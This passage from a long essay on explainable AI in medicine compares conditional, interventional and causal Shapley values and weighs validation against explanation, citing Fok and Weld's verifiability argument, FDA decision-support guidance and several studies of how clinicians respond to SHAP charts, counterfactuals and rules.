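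The correction is easier to justify when the suppressor is also a real cause. In another invented example, a high body mass index raises the chance of diabetes, and both raise two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values for a high body mass index are negative because excess weight partly accounts for the high blood sugar. Someone could easily read them as a sign that being overweight protects against diabetes. The cc-Shapley value is positive. Martin and Haufe also tried both methods on laboratory measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target by itself. Its ordinary values were mixed or negative, while its corrected values stayed slightly positive.

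### Three ways to fill in the unknown features

Every Shapley calculation has to run the model with some features unknown, and researchers disagree about which values to use for them. Suppose a model uses lactate and ignores blood pressure. A patient's lactate raises the output 20 points above the average. If we knew only that his blood pressure was low, we would expect his lactate to raise the output by 12 points.

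Conditional Shapley values fill in unknown features with values typical of patients who share the known ones. If blood pressure is added first, it gets 12 points and lactate gets the remaining 8. If lactate is added first, it gets all 20. Averaged over the two orders, blood pressure gets 6 points, even though the model ignores it, and lactate gets 14.

Interventional Shapley values, which some papers call marginal, fill in the unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are. Blood pressure gets 0 and lactate gets 20. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way and used this version as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was correct and that researchers who tried to improve on it were making SHAP worse. They distinguish the facts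 about a patient from the inputs of the program. Typing in a different blood pressure doesn't change the lactate entry, so the calculation shouldn't change it either. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs determine the output.

Janzing and colleagues support this with linear models, for which they take the correct score to be a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average. The interventional scores came closer to that than the conditional ones. The test is fair if the aim is to describe the model, but it can't show that this is the right aim. Anyone who wanted to credit blood pressure for its link with lactate would reject this definition of the correct score.

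Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do want to credit such links if they are causal. Their method fills in the unknown features with the values they would take if someone had set the known features in the patient. If low blood pressure raised the man's lactate by starving his tissues of oxygen, blood pressure gets 6 points and lactate 14. If an infection lowered his blood pressure and separately raised his lactate, setting the pressure would not have changed the lactate, and the scores are 0 and 20. The same data fit both accounts. Heskes and colleagues construct four causal graphs for two features that produce identical data, and all four have the same conditional values and the same interventional values.

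Heskes and colleagues object to interventional Shapley values because a root cause that works only through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit. They illustrate this with a model of bicycle hire in Washington. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, had temperatures of about 13°C and nearly equal predictions. Interventional values explained both predictions by the temperature. Causal values also reflected the season, since 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. People tend to explain things that way too. Heskes and colleagues left it to later user studies to test whether practitioners prefer causal values.

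| Version | Value of the model with only the features in S known | Causal knowledge it needs | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Average output for patients who share those features | None | What the evidence is, if the model is accurate |
| Interventional | Average output after typing those features into everyone's record | Only that inputs determine the output | Why the model gave this output |
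| Causal | Average output if someone set those features in the patients themselves | A partial causal order of the features, and which groups of them share a hidden cause | How changes in patients would move the model's output |

The conditional version counts as evidence because an accurate model's average output for a group of patients is that group's risk. cc-Shapley values address the same question without collider bias, but they require the most knowledge, since computing them takes a full causal graph that includes the disease. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests splitting the score to show users which part comes from the model and which from links between the features. This seems more sensible than choosing one version and calling it SHAP.

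No version in the table shows what is making the man ill or how treatment would affect him. Causal Shapley values are the most likely to mislead because of their name. They describe causes of the model's output, and one cause of a high output is a vasopressor in the record. Even with a perfect causal graph, the drug would keep its positive score unless its good effects on the other features outweighed the points the model adds for it. Martin and Haufe found the same thing when they computed causal Shapley values for the breakfast example, where a large breakfast still came out as protective.

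### Changing the record and changing the patient

Changing a model's input does not change the patient. In the PREDICT example, the woman's predicted risk falls from 11% to 8% when the user alters one entry, but her arteries are the same as before. For some features, a doctor could not make the corresponding change in the patient at all. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, a study of brain scans, points out that interventional Shapley values assume that one brain region can grow or shrink independently of the others, which cannot happen in a real brain.

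The wording of an explanation can blur the difference. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a study in which ten cardiologists and internists reviewed three patient cases with SHAP plots, LIME explanations and statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". A doctor would read that sentence as a forecast of what treatment would achieve, but, like the counterfactual about the man's lactate, it describes only the model's output for a different record. The forecast might be right, since trials have shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, but that evidence is about cholesterol and would not carry over to other features. The clinicians rated a SHAP summary of the whole model highest, at 4.5 out of 5, and one praised it for highlighting "the most important risk drivers". "Drivers" is a causal word, but ratings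 for clarity do not show whether the clinician meant it causally.

Researchers make the same mistake. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* (2026), a review of exploratory analysis in medicine, says that readers often take important features for causes of disease and that authors may describe them that way without noticing. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists causal readings among the common misinterpretations of interventional SHAP. It also shows that SHAP plots can mislead about how a model's output depends on the recorded data. In one example, a plot of age scores across many patients looks stable but misrepresents how the output changes when only age changes, because the scores of other features, such as chest pain on exercise, also depend on age.

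Calling an explanation "causal" doesn't settle which kind of change is meant. CHAI describes a tool called ReX that finds the parts of an image sufficient to make a model give its classification. Its explanations are causal, but the effect they explain is the model's answer. CHAI thinks that health professionals can cope with the distinction once warned of the danger. That is plausible for drugs and diseases they know well, but it is much less clear how often clinicians go wrong. The smoking episode involved policy-makers reading a table of statistics, and a complaint in a review doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

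### Where a marker is enough

It goes too far to demand that every reason a doctor might want be a cause. NT-proBNP is a protein fragment that the heart releases into the blood when its walls stretch. Doctors around the world test for it because a high level is good evidence of heart failure. But the fragment is a marker, which means it accompanies the disease without causing it. It does nothing itself, so removing it from the blood would not help anyone.

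A strictly causal method gives markers no credit. Martin and Haufe show this with do-Shapley, which uses the real outcome in place of the model's output and sets every feature by intervention. It comes closest to answering what treatment would change, and in the breakfast example it gives glucose a score of zero for diabetes. This is correct, because a high reading is an effect of diabetes, and changing it would neither cause nor cure the disease. But a doctor who wants to know why the software suspects diabetes needs to know about the glucose. cc-Shapley values still give glucose credit because they allow the feature under study to be only a marker.

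Lists of markers can be very informative to someone who knows what they mark. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The model gave one patient a 93% probability of readmission, and the six features that raised it most were all drugs from the last stay: two steroids, two chemotherapy drugs, a drug that accompanies chemotherapy and a treatment for nausea. Stopping the nausea treatment would not keep the patient at home, but an oncologist would see at once that this person was having aggressive chemotherapy and that the cancer was probably not responding. Caruana and colleagues state that the model is not causal and leave such inferences about the patient's condition to the human expert.

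Causal methods also need a causal graph, and for most patients nobody has a complete one. Heskes and colleagues call a fully specified causal model "hardly realistic" in practice, so their method uses a partial order instead. Martin and Haufe assume that no hidden factor causes two of the variables, and they admit that such assumptions usually oversimplify. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data, but the four graphs with identical data show that this can't work in general without further assumptions. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they may disagree, and charts built on their different graphs would look equally authoritative.

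A correct graph would not be enough for the man in the high-dependency unit either. It would show that a bowel leak and adrenaline can each cause high lactate, which his doctor already knows. The doctor wants to know which one is raising his lactate tonight. Finding out takes an examination, a scan or a change of drug, because the existing data can't settle the question, however the 40 points are divided among them.

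Whether a prediction has to be causal depends on what the doctor will do with it. If the surgeon is deciding which of six patients to see first, the vasopressor is a good reason to start with this man. Van Geloven and colleagues accept ordinary predictions for purposes such as planning care or offering patients psychological support. Problems arise when the decision changes the risk that the model predicts. Withdrawing care because of a low score is especially dangerous, as with the asthma patients, because that care may be keeping the score low. A high score at least prompts someone to check on the patient, although it doesn't show that more aggressive treatment would help.

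For treatment decisions, van Geloven and colleagues want models to predict the risk under each option the doctor is considering, instead of explaining their predictions better. The man's doctor would then see one figure for continuing the vasopressor and another for stopping it. Existing models often don't do this, even when their developers intend them to guide treatment. A review of models for patients on heart-lung bypass support found that all 58 studies used only patients who received the treatment, although the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

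Predicting a patient's outcome under each treatment option is hard. Ordinary prediction methods are enough only with data from randomised trials, which tend to be small and exclude many kinds of patient. With routine records, developers also need to know what led doctors to treat some patients and not others, and when each treatment started and stopped. Even then, van Geloven and colleagues would want a trial comparing patients in hospitals that use the model with patients in hospitals that do not.

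## The case for testing predictions instead of explaining the model

A trial can measure whether fewer patients come to harm in hospitals that use the model, without anyone having to explain it. Some researchers think medicine should judge all prediction software by testing how often it is right and for which patients. Others think doctors also need a way to check a prediction, which an explanation of how the model works seldom provides.

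### Validation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) write that people hope explanations will build trust among health workers, show how decisions were made and perhaps reduce bias. They argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to reach the same goals, and they warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used in the clinic.

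Validation means comparing a model's predictions with what happened to patients who were not in its training data. In internal validation, those patients come from the same source as the training data, while in external validation they come from other hospitals or regions. External validation is harder to pass because a model can learn local patterns that make it accurate in one place but not elsewhere, such as one ward's practice of ordering lactate only when a nurse is already worried.

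Ghassemi and colleagues see a use for explanations of how a model behaves in general. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar Ghassemi gave in 2020, reports the view that explanations belong in audits, while doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. In the pneumothorax example, an auditor who looks at a thousand heat maps will notice that the maps keep highlighting chest drains, but a doctor who sees one map, with the drain beside the collapsed lung, has little reason to suspect a problem.

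This alternative depends on someone doing the tests. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that only a few of the studies it covers tested their models on data from other institutions. The studies often included heat maps or feature scores but less often measured how good those explanations were. A hospital that follows the advice to rely on validation may find that little has been done for the model it buys.

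### Treatments nobody can explain

A second argument for testing is that doctors already use treatments without fully understanding how they work. They gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone worked out how it acts, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Confidence in explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because a theory of how cancer spreads implied that this would prevent recurrence, but trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers had plausible reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial, those who took it with a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer than those who did not. If medical theories can fail like this, a plausible explanation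 of a prediction is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

People who argue this way also draw a different lesson from the asthma case. They point out that nobody had tested the model for deciding whom to admit. They would restrict each model to the decisions on which someone has measured its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. A readable model may even increase the risk of misuse if its sensible-looking features tempt people to use it for other decisions.

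Critics have called a preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because some patients will die of the diagnoses those models miss. Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that a model benefits patients only through what doctors and patients make of its output, so a preference for the more accurate black box may itself be the lethal prejudice.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the comparison with drugs is misguided. Medicine requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for example, because someone has to control the ways these machines can fail. They see not knowing why a treatment works as a gap to fill rather than a standard for new tools. The scurvy story supports them. A model moved to a hospital that keeps its records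 differently is a little like lemon juice stored in copper. Both worked where they were tested, but the test results don't show which changes will make them fail.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers need not choose between validation and explanation, because they can provide both. They add that explanations can help with testing by exposing clinically implausible models before anyone spends money on a trial. The case for validation does not refute this, since explanations could still be useful alongside tests even if they cannot replace them.

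### The patient who is an exception

A model's average accuracy does not show a doctor whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. Suppose a hospital tests the deterioration model on 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and 500 of them deteriorate. On this test the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match how often the event happens. But suppose 100 of those patients were on adrenaline and only 20 of them deteriorated, while 480 of the other 900 (53%) did. Then 50% is far too high for the man if his vasopressor is adrenaline, even though the model passed the test.

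More testing could uncover this, but only if the records distinguish adrenaline from other vasopressors and someone thinks to check. Patients can also be unusual in ways that too few others share to test. The doctor knows which drug is in the pump and can spot the exception without a study.

The example doesn't show that the doctor needs a feature-importance chart. The chart helps by revealing that the model uses lactate and vasopressors, but a fixed list of the model's inputs would reveal that too. The chart adds that these two features mattered a lot to the prediction for this man. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that users can judge whether such a claim makes sense in a single case. Cinà and colleagues reply that this doubt applies mostly to images, where highlighting a region does not show what the model detected in it. In health records, a feature such as glucose has a clear meaning, so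 a doctor who sees that the model treated a worrying result as harmless has a reason to distrust the prediction.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats a model's opacity as a problem only if it interferes with making the model work in new settings or with clinicians making good decisions. Validation addresses the first concern directly but gives clinicians less help in deciding when to overrule the model. That may be why Blackman and Veerapen (2025), after reviewing the arguments on both sides, find a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A clinician who makes the decision is at least in a position to notice a case the model gets wrong.

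### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider people in that clinician's position, who receive a recommendation about one case and have to decide. They argue that an explanation helps such a person only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the recommendation is correct. They set aside other uses of explanations, such as debugging a model.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers yes or no. With only the answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. That takes seconds, and it works however the AI found the path. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take impractically long to find but are quick to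 check.

A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Even a valid path may not be enough if the task changes slightly. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't answer it, because the person would still have to work out the paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would help and that drawing only one would not.

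A checkable answer is valuable even when the AI is usually wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, and the person accepts its correct answers and solves the remaining cases with their usual accuracy h, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the same person would reach 94%. The formula assumes that checking the AI's answers never fails and that the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the rest, so real gains would be smaller.

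### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 results from published experiments. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and whether the person and the AI did better together than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The results below are grouped by type of explanation.

| Explanation | Results | Allowed checking | Team beat both person and AI |
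|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance (tables or highlighted text) | 18 | 0 | 0, and 1 unclear |
| Heat maps on images | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Written rationale | 5 | 2 | 2, and 1 unclear |
| Interactive written rationale | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Similar examples | 1 | 0 | 0, and 1 unclear |
| Highlighted path through a maze | 1 | 1 | 1 |

People working with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone in five cases, the only five in which the explanation let them check the AI's answer. None of those explanations used feature importance. In the three unclear cases, the team also did better than either alone, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

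Fok and Weld give two reasons why feature importance seldom helps. First, the AI may be wrong for a believable reason. In their example, a film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise, which looks like good evidence. Second, the AI may be right for a bad reason. The person may then reject a correct answer, and even if they don't, they still have to solve the problem from scratch. Highlighting can work on other tasks. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence from a reliable source saying he was born in Ulm, the person can check the answer by reading that sentence.

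The two columns match closely, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and knowing that an experiment had succeeded could have influenced their judgment. The five successes all come from mazes or from questions with a known answer, so the kind of task, rather than the kind of explanation, could account for them. Only one of the 29 results concerns medicine, an experiment on sepsis treatment that showed clinicians feature importance. The table supports the claim that feature importance rarely makes a team perform better than the person or the software would alone. It is much weaker evidence about doctors, who will make the decision whether or not they can outperform the software.

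Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A path through a maze is just as useful if the AI guessed the answer and drew the path afterwards. This makes the "ersatz understanding" charge much weaker against explanations that people can check, but the charge still applies to a bar chart, which they can't check.

### Replies since 2023

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) agree that an explanation must improve decisions to be worth giving, but they do not think being checkable is valuable in itself. They judge an explanation by whether it helps the person learn the true state of the world, such as whether the patient has the disease.

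The argument starts with an ideal decision-maker who has all the patient's data and uses it perfectly. An explanation can't help this person, because the software computes it from the data and the prediction, so it adds no information. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the data by themselves. Before recruiting any doctors, researchers can measure how much better the ideal decision-maker does with the data than without it. If the difference is small, no explanation can help much.

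In one example, Guo and colleagues consider a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and doing nothing scores 0.5, so a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above one half. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimate that perfect use of the data would add about 0.12 to the average score of the best policy that treats every patient alike, an increase of roughly a quarter. They then measure how much someone could learn about the disease from each of four kinds of explanation alone. LIME and SHAP reveal less than examples of similar patients do, and all four reveal far less than the data.

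This correction is useful because a doctor could easily check a claim that has no bearing on the decision. But it doesn't undermine Fok and Weld's main point. A path through a maze gives an ideal solver no new information either, but it helps real people by saving them the search. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on decisions made with AI, which found that explanations brought no significant improvement.

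Clinicians may be able to check heat maps on one task and not on another. Fok and Weld classed heat maps as impossible to check, but their two heat-map results came from general image classification. A radiologist can look at the marked part of a chest film and see whether anything is wrong there, so the radiologists' gain of 4.7 percentage points from heat maps may still fit the theory. Explanations don't always help with medical images, though. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey, describes ten clinicians who estimated the length of pregnancies from ultrasound. They gained a lot from the software's predictions but not significantly more from its explanations.

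Some developers now design AI tools so that clinicians can check the output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that kidney specialists and obstetricians became more confident in their diagnoses when they could inspect the AI's evidence, although more confident diagnoses are not necessarily more accurate. *EviGen* (2026) describes software that writes clinical rationales step by step so that a reader can verify them. Its developers expect busy clinicians to miss errors anyway, so they trained a second model to flag doubtful steps, which leaves clinicians to decide how far to trust the flags.

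### What a doctor can check in time

Checking for a fracture on an X-ray is similar to checking the maze. The software draws a box, and the doctor looks inside it for a break. As with the maze, the check is one-sided, because if the software reports no fracture, the doctor has to search the whole film. Checking also takes skill, and a new doctor may look straight at a hairline fracture and not see it. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research on groups, which found that one member with the right answer can persuade the others only if they know enough to recognise it.

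Other predictions need a test. If software flags that a patient may be unable to empty his bladder, a nurse can check with an ultrasound scanner in a few minutes, and no explanation is necessary. If it flags a possible leak at the join in the man's bowel, a CT scan may settle the question within hours, but it means moving a sick man and exposing him to radiation. Both predictions name a condition, which tells the doctor where to look. "50% risk of deterioration" doesn't, so the doctor has a practical reason to want causes that has nothing to do with how the model works.

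The outcome also comes too late to help the doctor judge the deterioration prediction. By tomorrow it will be clear whether the man got worse, but if the doctor acts on the alert and he stays well, nobody will know whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. Tonight the doctor can check the model's inputs, such as whether the vasopressor is still running. This may expose a bad prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong when the inputs are correct.

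Death within a year is even less like the maze, because no examination today can settle it. Even after the year is over, one person's outcome doesn't make a 30% risk estimate right or wrong. Fok and Weld make the same point with two loan applicants who have identical records and get the same prediction from the AI. One repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to call a lender wise for following the advice in one case and foolish in the other. They suggest that relying on an AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

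When nobody can check a prediction, that expectation has to come from the model's past performance, which validation measures. Fok and Weld describe photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it goes wrong. A doctor could treat a one-year forecast the same way if the developers had tested it on enough kinds of patient to identify those for whom it is unreliable.

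### What US law requires

American regulation of decision-support software also depends partly on whether a doctor can review a recommendation, but it requires less than verification. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, which puts it outside the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from the kind of medical information clinicians use in caring for a patient, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Its purpose must also include enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily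 on those recommendations.

Under the guidance, software has to meet this condition only to avoid regulation as a medical device. Companies can still market a program that fails it, but under FDA oversight.

To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built the algorithm and on what data, and report the results of clinical validation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for each patient. The agency thus treats test results, along with the facts about the patient, as part of the basis that a doctor reviews. One of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the condition for three reasons. Doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record, they can't judge whether its results would hold for their own patients, and they aren't told the "key variables that influenced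 the recommendations". A feature-importance list might fix the last problem, but not the other two.

The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It says people over-rely on automated suggestions more when they have to act urgently. Its examples of regulated devices include alarms for sepsis or stroke and software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration. The model that put the man at 50% would almost certainly count as a device, however good its chart was.

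The FDA's treatment of software doesn't match how easily doctors can check its answers. Software that finds fractures is always a device because it analyses images, although its answers are among the easiest to check. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant from the patient's characteristics and published evidence, as long as it meets the other conditions. Doctors can't check that estimate in advance, but they can review what it is based on and have time to do so.

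The boundary is also vague. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. For software that counts as a device, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

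## Whether clinicians reject feature importance

The makers of a deterioration model have to choose what to show beside the 50%, whatever the FDA decides about the model. People on both sides of the argument make claims about what clinicians will accept, and researchers have now shown feature-importance charts to enough nurses and doctors to test some of those claims. Most of these clinicians liked the charts. However, some could not use the kind of list they had asked for, and others rated an explanation well but would not have repeated it to a colleague.

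### Attribution against counterfactuals and rules

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the case of the man in the high-dependency unit, in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They surveyed 39 nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. The model was a neural network, trained on more than 284,000 hospital admissions, that estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Everyone considered the same five patients, whom the researchers had created by altering real records. The model rated all five as high risk.

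For each patient, participants first read a table of measurements and ranked the five that best showed the patient was in danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order. One was an attribution chart made with Integrated Gradients. Another was a counterfactual, which showed the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and other measurements beside the healthier values that would have taken the patient out of the riskiest 5%. The third was a rule of the form "if lactate is above 1.4 and breathing rate is above 20, then high risk". After each explanation, participants could change their ranking, and they rated three statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

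| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on every measure. After Brown and colleagues adjusted for the order of the explanations, the patient and the participant's background, it led by 0.17 to 0.23 points on the three ratings. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, about a fifth of the distance between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". At the end of the survey, participants also rated each type of explanation in general. Attribution's lead on trust was about as large as before, but neither that lead nor its leads on understanding were statistically significant. This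 may simply reflect a shortage of data, since each person gave only one such rating per type instead of five.

The design also favored attribution somewhat. The attribution chart showed every feature in the patient's counterfactual and rule, and usually more, because it always included the five features with the largest scores. That may account for some of the re-ranking, since people can only be influenced by features they see. No one rated a prediction that came without an explanation or one that looked wrong, so the survey shows only which of three explanations clinicians prefer when the patient is plainly ill.

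Eighteen of the 39 respondents wanted to see several types of explanation together. Of those 18, 15 included counterfactuals and 15 included attribution. Physicians considered explanations more important after the survey than before it, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter.

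Attribution had a much bigger lead in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026), which reports interviews with twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All of them looked at the same patient. A prototype warning system had used seven blood values to predict that the patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Twelve of the 15 ranked the system's SHAP chart above a table of counterfactuals and a rule with two conditions.

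Several participants did not understand the chart's axis or units at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared this up. The counterfactual table caused more trouble. Six people thought its three rows were measurements taken at successive times, but they were separate what-if scenarios. A cardiologist pointed out that one of the suggested sodium levels "would be incompatible with life", and worried that someone might give a blood transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin.

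These interviews also give some idea of how often clinicians read explanations as advice about treatment. Six of the 15 thought the counterfactuals helped in choosing treatment, and one of them said the table showed which therapeutic paths to pursue. Four said something similar about the SHAP chart. Some of this is reasonable. For example, one cardiologist would have used the chart as a prompt to look into anaemia. But the table describes only the model, and some experienced specialists seem to take it for more than that.

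Ten of the 15 said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own view of the patient. They expected NT-proBNP, the marker of a stretched heart, to rank first, and it did. Some complained that the two-condition rule told them what they already knew. The chart's main message can't have surprised them much either, so they may have liked it partly because it confirmed their judgement while showing more of the patient's data. Haas and colleagues used one patient and one interviewer who had helped to develop the prototype, and recruited through professional networks, so the size of the preference is less certain than its direction.

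### Features the doctor does not work with

A European consortium ran into difficulty with a model whose features are much less familiar than NT-proBNP, which cardiologists test for routinely. Its software is meant to detect cachexia, a dangerous wasting of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer before they have symptoms, using measurements that another program takes from PET/CT scans. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany who deal with the condition, and showed them a SHAP list for an imaginary patient. The features included the pancreas, the fat on the torso and particular muscles of the hip and buttock.

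Most of these 13 clinicians were open to explanations at first. Seven called an explanation essential and four called it nice to have. When asked what sort they wanted, they most often named the features behind the alert, which the SHAP list provided. Seven then said they were familiar with the features on the list, although further questions showed that some knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the list to judge whether the alert was right. Only two said they could, and both were specialists in nuclear medicine, who read such scans as part of their job.

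None of the oncologists, palliative care doctors and others who look after these patients felt able to use the explanation. Those who could use it do not usually meet the patients. They could pass it on in their reports, but one of them expected other doctors to read only the conclusion.

This is the best evidence that clinicians can find a feature-importance list useless, but it doesn't show that they reject the idea of one. The developers had chosen inputs to make the predictions accurate, and that choice also determined who could understand the explanation. The interviewers also set a harder test than Haas and colleagues did, asking whether the list would let the clinician assess the alert. A doctor can find a chart clear and pleasant to read but still be unable to use it to assess an alert.

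### Too simple to believe

Another complaint is that the scores look too simple. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands, from general practitioners to surgeons, for about half an hour each. The interviewer used a toy example to introduce a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a model made of short weighted rules. The paper's introduction suggests that feature importance may be hard to believe because it is so simple. One interviewee said that in complex decisions the scores were almost "not believable", and another asked whether things were really that simple. Even so, the group as a whole clearly preferred feature importance, which they could take in at a glance. Two said they might be biased because they had seen such charts before.

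The doubters had reason to wonder why anyone needed a complex model if a few bars can account for its prediction. Part of the answer is that the bars leave out interactions between features. The interviewee who found the scores hard to believe trusted the rules more because they showed how the decision was reached, but two people thought a long set of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. Röber and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that a simple chart matching a doctor's expectations will create the false sense of understanding Babic and colleagues warned about.

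About half of their interviewees also asked, without prompting, how the developers had built the model, including what data they had used, how large the sample was and how they had validated it. The ten clinicians in Toronto had likewise asked how certain each prediction was.

### What doctors would say to a colleague

Doctors may accept an explanation for their own use and still not want to repeat it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians at two German epilepsy centres about ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Both the doctors and a model had to decide whether each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a seizure with psychological causes. The software explained the model's choice in sentences built from templates. The attribution sentence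 named the two features that counted most according to LIME and concluded that the patient probably had the diagnosis the model chose. The counterfactual sentences described what would have pointed to each of the other two diagnoses, and a third version gave reasons for ruling those two out.

The physicians found the attribution sentences the clearest and most plausible of the three kinds of explanation, but were less impressed with their completeness. Most gave all three kinds low ratings when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

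Before seeing the software's sentences, the physicians had written their own explanations. Most often they called the case typical of a diagnosis. They also ruled out alternatives or listed symptoms, and many combined these approaches. One wrote that the course of the attack was typical of seizures from a particular part of the brain, and that the patient's brainwave recording showed matching activity on the left side. The software also listed symptoms and ruled out alternatives, so its arguments took a familiar form. But it used two features and the same wording every time, and the physicians thought an explanation should change with the difficulty of the case. They also had no information about how reliable the predictions or explanations were. It is harder to show with attribution that a case is typical, because doctors judge this from all the patients they have seen, and a list of scores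 for one patient contains nothing comparable.

This result is difficult to blame on feature importance alone. When LIME chose features that the medical experts did not consider relevant to the diagnosis, the software replaced them with lower-scoring features that the experts had approved. The physicians were therefore judging sentences that had been edited to be more plausible, which made them somewhat less faithful. The physicians also had little need of help, since all of them chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. Liedeker and colleagues did not ask whether physicians would glance at the sentence to check the prediction, which a physician might happily do without ever saying "because feature one is present" to another doctor.

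### Written reasons

If doctors explain things to each other in words, they might prefer software that does the same. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, report a strong preference for written explanations among 32 American clinicians whom they recruited through a freelancing website. Twenty-five were nurses or nurse practitioners and three were physicians. The model read the notes from a patient's admission to intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Participants compared four explanations:

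- the note with words highlighted by LIME
- the note with words highlighted by the network's attention weights, which show how heavily it weighted each word while processing the text
- three similar patients from the past
- a short written rationale with reasons for and against the predicted outcome

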